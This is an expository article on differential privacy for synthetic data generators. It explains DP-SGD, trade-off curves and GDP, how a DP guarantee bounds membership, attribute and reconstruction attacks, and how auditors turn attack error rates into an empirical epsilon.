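# Testing Differentially Private Generative Models with Membership, Attribute and Reconstruction Attacks

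## Differential privacy, synthetic data and the reasons for testing a proof

A hospital that wants to share its patient records with outside researchers can instead train a generative model on them and publish the model's output. The model learns patterns in the records, such as which diagnoses go with which ages and how long patients stay, and generates rows for patients who do not exist. These rows are called synthetic data. They can still expose real patients, because a generative model can memorise training examples and reproduce them almost exactly. In their survey *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature.

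Differential privacy (DP), the standard remedy, mathematically limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. A hospital that trains its generator under DP gets a proof of that limit. Researchers still test such models by attacking them. They try to work out from the model or its synthetic data who was in the training set and what the records contained, then compare their success with the most the DP limit allows.

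### What the proof covers

Let *D* be the hospital's table and *D′* the same table with one record removed. Two tables that differ like this are neighbouring datasets. Let *M* stand for everything the hospital does between the table and the release. *M* involves random choices, so one table can lead to many different outputs, each with its own probability. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-DP (epsilon, delta) if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in either order, and every set *S* of possible outputs,

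$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Suppose the hospital treated a 103-year-old with malaria, and *S* is the set of synthetic tables that contain such a patient. If δ is zero and ε is 1, her record can make such a table at most *e* (about 2.7) times as likely as it would have been without her. If ε is 10, the limit is about 22,000 times. The δ is a small extra allowance that lets a mechanism exceed the *e*^ε limit on rare occasions. Practitioners set it below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people in the data. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1/*n*^1.1 as an example, or about three in a million for 100,000 patients.

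The definition is strong because the limit must hold for every patient in every possible table, however unusual, even against an attacker who already knows all the other records. The hospital therefore does not have to guess what outsiders might know.

The value of ε means little, though, until the hospital has defined which datasets count as neighbours. Neighbouring datasets may differ by one added or removed record, or by one replaced record. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so a given ε is roughly twice as strong a guarantee under the replacement definition.

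The hospital also has to choose the privacy unit, the thing whose presence the proof hides. A patient with six admissions may have six rows. If the unit is the row, ε limits what each admission can change, but the limit for the whole patient is weaker, about 6ε. If the unit is the person, ε covers all six rows together. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend using the person or something larger wherever possible, but acknowledge that real systems can usually identify only accounts, and that two accounts for one person double that person's effective ε. They also note that the same fact can appear in several people's records, so a hereditary illness recorded for five relatives gets weaker protection than a fact recorded for only one patient.

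### Training with noise

Most of the neural generators in this field get their guarantee from DP-SGD, a modification of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary way to train a neural network. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the version that later work builds on. An obvious alternative would be to train normally and add noise to the finished parameters. But nobody has a good bound on how far one record can push those parameters over thousands of steps, and noise big enough for the worst case would ruin the model. DP-SGD limits the influence of each record during training instead. A single step goes like this:

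1. **Sample.** Each of the *N* records enters the batch independently with probability *L*/*N*, so that the batch holds *L* records on average.
2. **Clip.** For each record in the batch, compute its own gradient *g*, the direction in which that record would move the parameters. If *g* is longer than a threshold *C*, shrink it to length *C*.
3. **Sum and add noise.** Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every coordinate, and divide by *L*.
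4. **Update.** Move the parameters a small distance against this noisy average.
5. **Account.** Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

The proof depends on clipping. Without it, an unusual patient could have a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. After clipping, adding or removing her changes the sum of the gradients by at most *C*, and the noise is proportional to *C*. Sampling also helps because she has no effect on steps whose batches leave her out.

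The accounting combines thousands of small losses into one pair (ε, δ), and the result depends on how tight the mathematical analysis is. Abadi and colleagues analyse a run of 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best general theorem of the time gives ε ≈ 9.34. For the same run, their own method, the moments accountant, gives ε ≈ 1.26 because it tracks the distribution of the privacy loss more closely. The theoretical epsilon, the value given by the proof, is therefore an upper limit on the privacy loss, and a better proof can lower it without changing the algorithm.

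A property called post-processing extends the guarantee from the model to its synthetic data. If *M* is (ε, δ)-DP and *f* is any function that does not use the private records again, then applying *f* to the output of *M* is also (ε, δ)-DP. The hospital can therefore sample any number of rows from its generator, and plot them, filter them or train other models on them, with no further privacy loss. The condition on *f* is easy to break. If staff compare each synthetic table with the real one and discard the poor ones, they have used the real records again, and that comparison needs its own share of the privacy budget.

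### The generators

For tables, marginal-based methods still dominate. A marginal is a table of counts for a few columns, say the number of patients in each combination of age band and diagnosis. The algorithm measures selected marginals with noise, fits a probability distribution to the noisy counts and samples rows from it. PrivBayes chooses its marginals by privately learning a Bayesian network, a graph of which columns depend on which. MST links the columns through a maximum spanning tree, and AIM works in rounds, each time measuring a marginal that its current model estimates badly and that matters for the user's queries. The stated epsilons are not always comparable, because they can rest on different definitions of neighbouring datasets. *What do you want from theory alone?* (Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2024) lists PrivBayes under replacing a record and MST under adding or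 removing one.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, a generator that makes fake records and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In DPWGAN only the discriminator sees real records, so only its gradients need clipping and noise, and the privacy guarantee extends to the generator by post-processing. PATE-GAN uses the PATE method from *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016), in which many "teacher" models train on separate slices of the data and only a noisy count of their votes is passed on. In PATE-GAN the teachers are discriminators, and another discriminator trains on their noisy votes and then guides the generator.

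For text and images, developers usually start with a large language model or a diffusion model (an image generator that removes noise step by step) already trained on public data. They fine-tune it on the private records with DP-SGD and sample from the result. The privacy proof covers only the fine-tuning records, not the public data. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) describes a second route, which leaves the public model unchanged and applies the privacy protection at inference, when private data influences the output. This avoids private training, which is resource-intensive.

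### Three attacks on one record

For example, one row of the hospital's table records a woman's age (47), postcode, March admission, six-day stay and diagnosis of hepatitis C.

In a membership inference attack, the attacker has a patient's whole row and tries to find out whether it was in the training data. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker knows the patient's age, postcode and month of admission, and tries to infer the diagnosis. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker tries to recover all or most of the row, and may start with only a general idea of what the hospital's patients are like.

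The harm an attack does depends on the table. Learning that someone was once a patient at a large general hospital reveals little, whereas learning that she was in a table of hepatitis patients reveals her diagnosis. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) considers which attacks matter for a real release. In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published synthetic records, made with PrivBayes at an overall ε of 9.98, that represent about 166,000 single births in 2014. Each record has six fields, including the mother's age, the number of children she has had and the baby's weight. A health organisation that holds full records for its own members might try to reconstruct everyone else's. A chain of baby shops, which can guess a baby's birth date and sex from purchases, might want to know how many children a customer has. A curious neighbour might start with only the published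 statistics. The definition of DP guards against an attacker who knows every record but one. None of these attackers knows that much, and none is mainly trying to learn whether someone is in the table.

Audits, experiments that attack a mechanism to measure its privacy loss, still mostly use membership inference. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that anyone who can reconstruct a record can also tell that it was in the data, so a successful reconstruction is also a successful membership attack. Membership inference is the more sensitive test because the attacker has to guess only one bit.

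Two rates describe how well the attack works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly identifies as members. Overall accuracy can hide a serious leak. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and an attacker labels 20 of the members and one non-member as members and everyone else as non-members. The accuracy is just under 51%, barely better than guessing, but 20 of the 21 people the attacker named were in the data. Researchers therefore prefer to report TPR at a low FPR, in this case a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1%.

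Attackers also differ in their access. In the terms that Annamalai and colleagues use, a black-box attacker sees the synthetic data and a description of the algorithm. A white-box attacker sees the trained model and its parameters too. An active white-box attacker can interfere with training as well, for instance by swapping the target's gradient for one that is easy to spot afterwards. (Other authors draw the lines differently. For Cummings and colleagues, a black-box attacker on a machine learning model already has its final parameters.)

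If the hospital publishes only the synthetic rows and not the generator, outsiders are black-box attackers. The proof covers the generator, and the rows inherit its guarantee through post-processing. The limit therefore also holds against a white-box attacker, and a black-box attack tests it only indirectly. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), a study of text from privately fine-tuned language models, describes the attacker's task as much harder with the synthetic data alone, but still reports strong membership inference and some significant reconstruction.

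### Why test a proof

The simplest reason to test is that the proof covers an algorithm, while the hospital runs a program that may not implement it correctly. Annamalai and colleagues audited six implementations of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN and found violations in five, including one library that reused its random seed, so its noise was not random. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Near, Darais and Lefkovitz (2025) use the term "privacy hazards" for common pitfalls in putting the mathematics into practice.

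A program without bugs can also violate the assumptions of its privacy accounting. The calculation for DP-SGD usually assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Most software instead shuffles the table and cuts it into batches of equal size because that is faster, and Abadi and colleagues already described doing this while analysing the independent version. Ponomareva and colleagues cite work in which the true ε under shuffling was up to four times the calculated one. They also warn about parts of modern networks that mix the records in a batch. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales each record's values using the batch average, so one patient affects the gradients of the others, and clipping her own gradient no longer bounds her total influence.

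Ponomareva and colleagues treat a guarantee with ε up to 1 as strong and up to 10 as reasonable, and regard one above 10 as empty on its own. They think the lower values are currently impractical for large language and diffusion models trained on text or images. The proof for such a model rules out very little, although real attackers may achieve far less than it permits, because the analysis of DP-SGD assumes that they see every intermediate version of the model. Ponomareva and colleagues also report that two training runs with the same (ε, δ) but different batch sizes and learning rates can leak quite different amounts, a difference that only measurement would reveal.

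Finally, attack results can help explain the risk to an ethics board, a regulator or the patients. Cummings and colleagues describe ε as "unitless, contextless", and few people outside the field can say what ε = 8 means for them. They may be given vague promises instead, as in NIST's example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in the database. It is easier to understand how often a team succeeded in recovering patients' diagnoses. An attack result is also easier to misread, because it gives a lower bound on the privacy loss, whereas a proof gives an upper bound.

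### Upper limits and lower limits

Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines describe the basic experiment in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*. A tester chooses two datasets that differ in one record, picks one at random and generates synthetic data from it. A simulated attacker then guesses which dataset was used. The tester repeats this many times. If *S* in the definition of DP is the set of outputs for which the attacker guesses that the record was present, the probability on the left of the formula is the attacker's TPR and the probability on the right is the FPR.

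Say the attacker reaches a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 5%, after enough repetitions that chance is not a worry. The ratio is 6, and the natural logarithm of 6 is about 1.8. With a negligible δ, no mechanism whose true ε is below 1.8 could have allowed this. If the hospital's software claims ε = 1, the claim is false, however good the proof looked on paper. If it claims ε = 4, the attack is consistent with the claim, and the true privacy loss lies somewhere between 1.8 and 4. The figure of 1.8 is an empirical epsilon. (With fewer repetitions it needs a correction for sampling error.)

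The attack can only give a lower bound on the true ε, which is the largest such log-ratio over all pairs of neighbouring datasets, all ways of scoring an output and all thresholds for saying "member". An experiment tries only one or a few pairs, with whatever attacks its designers thought of. Its result may be well below the maximum, and there is no way to tell from the result alone.

A low score therefore has several possible explanations. De Cristofaro's *Synthetic Data from (Differentially Private) Generative Models* lists some: the auditing procedure may need work, the attack may be weak, or the theoretical analysis may be too cautious, in which case the mechanism is more private than its proof guarantees. Haney and colleagues found this problem with the ready-made privacy scores in open-source packages. For every combination of dataset and algorithm they tried, they found a successful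 attack, and very often the packages' default settings had rated the same generator safe. They do not name the generators, so their result is stronger evidence against the scores than against DP.

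## What a DP guarantee implies for each attack

A DP guarantee with a given ε and δ limits the error rates that any attacker can achieve, whatever their method or computing power. Calculating an empirical epsilon goes in the opposite direction, from an attacker's measured error rates to an estimate of the privacy loss.

### Two limits on membership inference

Let *D* again contain the patient's record and *D′* lack it, and let *S* be the set of outputs that make the attacker answer "member". The definition of DP then reads

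$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta.$$

A second limit comes from the outputs outside *S*, for which the attacker answers "non-member". The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, so the probability that *M*(*D′*) falls outside *S* is at most *e*^ε times the probability that *M*(*D*) does, plus δ. The first of these probabilities is 1 − FPR. The other is the false negative rate (FNR), the share of members whom the attacker misses. Rearranging gives

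$$\mathrm{FNR}\ge e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

The first limit constrains an attacker who wants to name a few members with near-certainty, and the second constrains one who wants to find nearly all of them. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP exactly when it obeys both limits for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every *S*. An (ε, δ) guarantee is therefore equivalent to a limit on how well membership attacks can do.

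The limits can be drawn on a square, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the FNR on the vertical axis. A perfect attack sits in the bottom left corner, where both errors are zero. An attacker who ignores the output and guesses sits somewhere on the diagonal from the top left, where they label everyone a non-member, to the bottom right, where they label everyone a member. DP rules out every point below either of two straight lines. One starts on the vertical axis at 1 − δ and has slope −*e*^ε. The other has slope −*e*^−ε and meets the horizontal axis at 1 − δ. The lines cross where both errors equal (1 − δ)/(1 + *e*^ε). At ε = 0 and δ = 0 both lines lie on the diagonal, so no attack can do better than guessing. As ε grows, the crossing point moves towards the bottom left corner. Annamalai and colleagues also include the mirror image of the two lines above the diagonal, which covers attackers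 who do worse than guessing and could improve by reversing every answer.

Now set δ to zero and give the attacker even odds that the record was in the data. Accuracy is 1 minus the average of the two errors, and it peaks at the meeting point, where it equals *e*^ε/(1 + *e*^ε). That is about 73% at ε = 1, 98% at ε = 4 and 99.97% at ε = 8. If the attacker may wrongly accuse only 1% of non-members, the TPR can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 55% at ε = 4 and 99.97% at ε = 8. (For the last figure the first limit gives a number far above 100%, so the second one decides.)

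Ponomareva and colleagues consider ε values up to 10 reasonable, and many released models use 8 or 10. By itself, an ε that large guarantees almost no protection against membership inference. DP bounds an attack's true positive rate (TPR) in terms of its false positive rate (FPR) by TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. This bound limits the TPR only when the FPR is below about one in 3,000 at ε = 8, or one in 22,000 at ε = 10.

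Assuming even odds of membership overstates how confident an attacker can become in many real cases. With δ = 0, an output can multiply the odds that someone is a member by at most *e*^ε. If one resident in 100 has been a patient, the odds start at 1 to 99. The attacker's confidence that a given resident is a member can then rise from 1% to at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 36% at ε = 4 and 97% at ε = 8, so the rarity of membership protects people at the smaller values but does very little at ε = 8.

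### The whole trade-off curve

All these figures use a single pair (ε, δ), but a real mechanism satisfies many pairs. Each pair rules out different combinations of low FPR and low FNR, and an attack is bound by all of them. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) therefore describes a mechanism by its trade-off function *f*, which gives the lowest FNR that any attack can achieve at each FPR. A mechanism is *f*-DP if no pair of neighbouring datasets is easier to tell apart than *f* allows. The two straight lines above are the special case in which only one (ε, δ) pair is known.

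Their main example is Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP. Imagine that the attacker sees one number, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The mean is 0 if the record was absent and μ if it was present. A mechanism is μ-GDP if a membership attack on it is at least as hard as deciding which distribution the number came from. Written for the TPR, the limit is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR})+\mu\big),$$

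where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the hospital publishes its number of hepatitis patients with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, one patient shifts the result by one standard deviation, so the release is exactly 1-GDP. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3 an attacker can hold both errors to 7%, and they call that basically non-private.

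DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise thousands of times, and Dong and colleagues prove a central limit theorem under which long sequences of private steps approach μ-GDP. This approximation can understate the privacy loss. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* by computing the exact curve of a training run numerically, then finding the smallest μ whose curve never overstates the run's privacy. For runs with at least 400 steps and a noise multiplier σ of at least 2, they find that this μ overstates an attacker's best TPR-minus-FPR gap by at most two percentage points.

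One of their examples is an image classifier trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001, which is 1.57-GDP. At an FPR of 10%, that (ε, δ) pair alone allows a TPR above 99.9%, while the full curve allows 61%. The full curve gives a lower cap because the same run also satisfies other pairs. For example, it satisfies ε = 4 with a δ of about 0.016, and that pair alone caps the TPR at 56% for an FPR of 1%. Using all the pairs at once lowers that cap to 22%.

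The table compares the two ways of reading a guarantee. The values of μ come from Gomez and colleagues and are for Gaussian noise that meets each ε at δ = 0.00001.

| ε | Best accuracy, from ε alone | Best TPR at 1% FPR, from ε alone | μ | Best accuracy, from μ | Best TPR at 1% FPR, from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 0.27 | 55% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 98% | 55% | 0.92 | 68% | 8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 1.67 | 80% | 26% |
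| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 2.00 | 84% | 37% |

So a model released at ε = 8 or 10 has a much stronger guarantee than its ε alone implies, provided that its noise is close to Gaussian. The guarantee is still not strong, because an attacker who can identify a quarter of the members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members has learned a good deal. The ratio of TPR to FPR is also unbounded under μ-GDP. At μ = 1 it can be 9 at an FPR of 1% and 33 at an FPR of 0.01%, so a few confident identifications remain possible. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) accounts for this in translating existing guidelines for ε (with δ = 0) into μ. It recommends μ = ε/5 in general, and ε/3 only where rare events do not matter.

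The right-hand columns are not available for every generator. Gomez and colleagues prove that a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero does not imply any finite μ, because the mechanism might publish the raw table with probability δ. They also list PATE's noisy vote, which PATE-GAN uses, among the mechanisms whose curve has no known formula. Where a curve is available, it covers the synthetic rows as well as the model, since post-processing cannot move the curve closer to the corner.

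Comparing releases by μ also avoids the misleading rankings that ε can give when δ differs. For example, Gaussian noise at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than Gaussian noise at ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31), despite its larger ε.

### What a record adds to an attribute inference

An insurer knows that a man smokes heavily but does not know whether he has lung disease. It estimates the chance at 5%, based on what it knows about adults in general. A hospital then publishes synthetic data in which 20% of heavy smokers have lung disease, and the insurer raises its estimate to 20%.

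The odds have gone up by a factor of almost five, but this doesn't violate DP, even if the hospital used ε = 0.1, for which the factor in the definition is only 1.1. The insurer would have reached 20% even if the man had never gone to the hospital, because the figure came from thousands of other smokers' records. Similarly, in the textbook example, a study that finds a link between smoking and cancer can hurt a smoker whether or not he took part. The hospital releases the data so that people can learn such facts, and any ε small enough to prevent this would also make the data useless.

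To isolate the man's own contribution, we can assume the insurer has every record but his. It can work out the 20% from those records, so its odds that he is ill start at 1 to 4. The two possible tables, one listing him as ill and the other as healthy, are neighbours under the replacement definition, so with δ = 0 the release can multiply the odds by at most *e*^ε. The estimate can therefore rise from 20% to at most 21.6% at ε = 0.1, 40% at ε = 1, 93% at ε = 4 and 99.9% at ε = 8. (Under the add-or-remove definition the exponent doubles.) DP limits only this rise, not the earlier one from 5% to 20%, which came from the population.

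The calculation assumes that the insurer knows all the other records. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) points out that, without this knowledge, no bound on the change from prior to posterior belief can hold in general unless the attacker treats the records as independent. The insurer cannot do that, because it does not know the rate of disease among smokers and each smoker's record is evidence about the others. Once it knows all the other records, only the man's own record remains uncertain.

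A hospital therefore learns very little about its generator from an attribute attack's success rate alone. If 90% of patients with a certain profile share a diagnosis, an attacker who knows this will guess correctly for 90% of them, including those who were never in the training data. It is more useful to compare the success rate with that of the same guess made without the target's record.

### Reconstruction and the attacker's prior

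Reconstruction needs a definition of success, since an attacker may recover a record only roughly. Balle and colleagues use an error function ℓ, which measures how far a guess is from the true record, and a threshold η below which the guess counts as a hit. They describe what the attacker knows beforehand as a prior π, a probability distribution over possible records. A mechanism is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust, or ReRo, for that prior and error function if every attack, against every fixed set of other records, hits with probability at most γ:

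$$\Pr_{Z\sim\pi,\;w\sim M(D_-\cup\{Z\})}\big[\ell(Z,R(w))\le\eta\big]\le\gamma.$$

Here *D*₋ is the rest of the table, which the attacker knows, *Z* is the target record, *w* is the output and *R* is the attack. The baseline κ is the chance of a hit for an attacker who sees no output and makes the single best guess under the prior. γ is at most κ*e*^ε if the mechanism satisfies DP with δ = 0.

The proof starts with the mechanism run without the target's record. The output is then independent of the target, so no attack can hit with probability above κ. Putting the record back makes each output at most *e*^ε times as likely, so the chance of a hit grows by at most the same factor.

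The strength of the protection now depends on κ. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) compares reconstruction with membership inference by giving the attacker a list of *n* equally likely candidates for the missing record. Under the replacement definition, a sharper bound that Balle and colleagues take from earlier work on information flow limits the attacker's chance of picking the right record to *e*^ε/(*n* − 1 + *e*^ε). Membership inference is the case *n* = 2, where this bound is the limit on the attack's accuracy. The limit falls as *n* grows.

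| Candidates | Success without the output | Limit at ε = 1 | Limit at ε = 4 | Limit at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 73% | 98% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 10% | 23% | 86% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 5 in 100 million | 3 in a million |

A guarantee of ε = 8 limits how much evidence the output can carry about one person. The limit is loose enough that an attacker may be able to tell which of two records was in the table, but tight enough that they are very unlikely to recover a random nine-digit patient number, which has a billion possible values.

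The effect is stronger still for records with many independent parts. Suppose a record has 100 numeric values and the attacker knows only that it lies somewhere in a ball of radius 1. If a hit means landing within distance 0.5 of the record, κ is 0.5^100, or about 10⁻³⁰. Even at ε = 50, the attacker's success rate would be below one in 100 million. Balle and colleagues prove more generally that the chance of reconstruction shrinks exponentially if ε grows more slowly than the number of dimensions.

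Real priors are seldom so vague. Few fields in a hospital table are random, and an attacker who knows a patient's age, postcode and month of admission may have only a short list of likely diagnoses. For the Israeli birth records, with an ε of 9.98 and δ taken as zero, κ*e*^ε falls below 1 only for guesses that would otherwise succeed less than once in about 21,600 attempts. A baby shop could guess the number of children in a family correctly far more often than that, so this bound gives the family no protection against the shop. Cummings and colleagues note that η and γ may be poor indicators of privacy on their own, because they depend so heavily on the data distribution and the error function.

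Someone has to choose the prior and the error function for a reconstruction bound, and Balle and colleagues treat the definition of a successful reconstruction as a policy question. In a photograph of a car, for example, the number plate may matter while the background does not. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) reduces the guesswork by estimating the entropy of the data from samples. It then computes a reconstruction bound from that estimate and the sampling rate and noise level of every training run on the private records. An operator can also reverse the calculation to find the noise needed for a chosen bound.

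For DP-SGD, Hayes and colleagues derive a tighter limit on reconstruction than κ*e*^ε by using the algorithm's own output distributions. They compare Gaussian noise over all the training steps with the same noise plus a shift at each step whose random batch includes the target. The limit is the highest probability that an event can have under the shifted noise if its probability under the unshifted noise is κ. This equals 1 − *f*(κ), the highest TPR that the trade-off curve allows at an FPR of κ.

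Their bound also shows that ε alone does not determine the risk of reconstruction. They fixed ε at 4, δ at 0.00001 and the length of training at 100 steps, and gave the attacker ten candidates. The limit on the attacker's success rate was about 20% when each batch held 1% of the records on average, and about 35% when it held 99%. κ*e*^ε gives no limit here, because κ is 0.1 and *e*^4 is about 55, so their product exceeds 1. An attack they built came close to both limits, so the difference is not just a weakness of the proof.

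This gives a developer a possible reason to accept a large ε. Hayes and colleagues mention social networks, where membership is public and the harm lies in recovering private photos. That reason does not apply to a hepatitis register, where membership reveals the diagnosis.

### One bound for the three attacks

The trade-off curve covers attribute inference and reconstruction with the same formula. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, prove that for any *f*-DP mechanism

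$$\text{success}\le 1-f(\text{baseline}).$$

The baseline is the best success rate without the output, under the attacker's prior. For attribute inference it is the frequency of the likeliest value, and for reconstruction it is κ. The bound also covers singling out, in which the attacker finds a description that fits the unknown record and none of the known ones. (Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026), in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation*, list singling out among the three risks that anonymisation must minimise under European data protection law.)

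The argument extends the one for κ*e*^ε. Each possible target has a set of outputs on which the attack succeeds. Without the target's record, the mechanism produces an output in that set with probability at most the baseline, averaged over the prior. The trade-off curve limits how much adding the record can raise this probability, with the baseline in place of the FPR and the attack's success probability in place of the TPR.

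For the 1.57-GDP classifier, an attacker who could guess a field correctly 10% of the time without the model can be right at most 61% of the time with it. The limit is 22% for a baseline of 1%, and 1.6% for a baseline of one in 10,000. For any baseline, the gain is at most the largest gap between TPR and FPR on the curve, which is 57 percentage points for this model.

Kulynych and colleagues apply the bound to the state-level figures of the 2020 US census, released at ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For attribute inference, the usual conversion from ε allows a gain of more than 99 percentage points, an earlier and more careful method allows 73, and theirs allows 52. They find practically no gain for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, but an attacker who calls everyone healthy is already right 99.99% of the time. Average accuracy therefore has almost no room to rise, and it depends very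 little on whether the attacker identifies the few people who are ill.

The tighter conversion also requires less noise for the same limit on risk. When the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of sentences and limited any reconstruction attack to a gain of 15 points, the reduction in noise raised accuracy from 52% with the earlier method to 70%. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, a summary by two members of the team for a European health-data project, describes a Gaussian mechanism for which the standard conversion puts the risk at 99% and theirs puts it at 26%.

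The bound on an attacker's success falls with the baseline, and Kulynych and colleagues warn that an organisation could choose a low baseline to make its release look safe. They suggest basing it on what a plausible attacker would know. A marketer who targets nobody in particular might guess a patient's HIV status from national prevalence, while a journalist might know the patient's demographics and start from a higher figure. For a public release, they prefer the bound on the attacker's gain over the baseline, which holds for every baseline. The bound on success can also be loose. They tighten it for yes-or-no attributes whose two values are not equally common, and only conjecture that it is the best possible in general.

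### Why reconstruction implies membership inference

An attacker who can reconstruct records accurately can also infer membership. Given two candidate records, one of which was in the training data, the attacker runs the reconstruction and picks the candidate closer to the result. Balle and colleagues show that this choice is always correct if the reconstruction error is less than half the distance between the candidates and the error function obeys the triangle inequality. A mechanism that prevents membership inference by a fully informed attacker therefore also prevents accurate reconstruction.

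A DP guarantee also limits attribute inference, but only when the inference depends on the target's own record. An attacker who can infer a patient's diagnosis from her record's effect on the output can distinguish a table that lists her with hepatitis from one that lists her without it. A correct guess based on what smokers have in common reveals nothing about who was in the table, and neither does reconstructing a record so common that anyone could have guessed it.

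The reverse implication fails because a membership test that is nearly perfect for one candidate can be nearly useless for searching a billion. Consider a test at the limit for ε = 8, with both error rates at 0.034%. An attacker who wants a patient's nine-digit number could try all one billion possibilities and keep those the test accepts. The true number would almost certainly be among them, along with about 335,000 false ones. Picking one at random would succeed about three times in a million, the same figure as in the table of candidates.

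Protection against reconstruction does guarantee DP in one setting, where the attacker has narrowed the target down to two records. Reconstruction is then the same task as membership inference. Balle and colleagues consider attackers who believe that one of the two records is *e*^ε times as likely as the other. If, for every such pair, no attack on the output does better than guessing the likelier record, then the mechanism is ε-DP.

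## Turning attack results into a measured epsilon

DP constrains an attack's true error rates, but an auditor can only estimate those rates from a limited number of trials. An attack may by chance make fewer errors in those trials than its true rates predict, so the auditor has to account for this chance variation before converting the error counts into an empirical epsilon.

### The standard procedure

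Suppose the hospital wants to audit its own generator. The procedure that Annamalai and colleagues used for tabular generators goes like this:

1. Choose two neighbouring datasets, *D* with the target record and *D′* without it. (If the proof uses the replacement definition, *D′* has a different record in its place.)
2. Run the whole mechanism many times on each dataset, with fresh randomness every time.
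3. Give every output a score that is higher the more the output looks as if it came from *D*.
4. Choose a threshold, using runs set aside for this purpose. The attack answers "member" when a score reaches the threshold.
5. On the remaining runs, count the false positives among the outputs from *D′* and the false negatives among the outputs from *D*.
6. Replace each observed error rate with an upper confidence limit, written ᾱ for the FPR and β̄ for the FNR.
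7. Convert the two limits into an empirical epsilon:

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{emp}}=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha-\delta}{\bar\beta},\ \ln\frac{1-\bar\beta-\delta}{\bar\alpha},\ 0\right\}$$

The two logarithms are the two limits on membership inference, solved for ε.

Most auditors use the Clopper-Pearson method for step 6. If the attack made *k* errors in *n* runs, the limit is the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would happen only 2.5% of the time. This is the 97.5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*. The method uses the exact binomial distribution rather than a normal approximation, which is unreliable for very rare errors. Each limit needs 97.5% confidence for a 95% result because either limit can fail and the two risks add up, as Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection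 Bias*. The 95% means that if the hospital repeated the whole audit many times, at most one audit in 20 would give a figure above the true ε.

The correction can be large. An attack with a TPR of 30% at an FPR of 5% gives an ε of 1.8 if the rates are exact. If the auditor observed those rates in 100 runs per dataset, the empirical epsilon is only 0.6, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 runs and 1.7 for 10,000.

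### The maximum auditable epsilon

Now suppose that the attack is perfect and makes no errors in 500 runs on each dataset. The auditor still cannot conclude that the error rates are zero. With 95% confidence for each rate, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%, and the formula gives ln(0.994/0.006), or about 5.1. A generator that published its training table unchanged would get the same score. (At 97.5% for each rate, which makes the whole result hold with 95% confidence, the figure is 4.9.)

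Annamalai and colleagues call this ceiling the maximum auditable epsilon. It is roughly ln(*n*/3) for *n* runs per dataset and 95% confidence for each error rate, so raising it by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many runs.

The ceiling on measured ε can hide a real fault. An old version of one PrivBayes implementation added too little noise, which made its true ε about twice the claimed one. The audit measured 2.03 for a claimed ε of 1 and 3.92 for a claimed ε of 2, close to the true values. At a claimed ε of 4, it detected a violation but underestimated its size, and at 10 it detected no violation. The audit used 2,000 test models, which allow a maximum measured ε of about 5.6 if split evenly between the two datasets.

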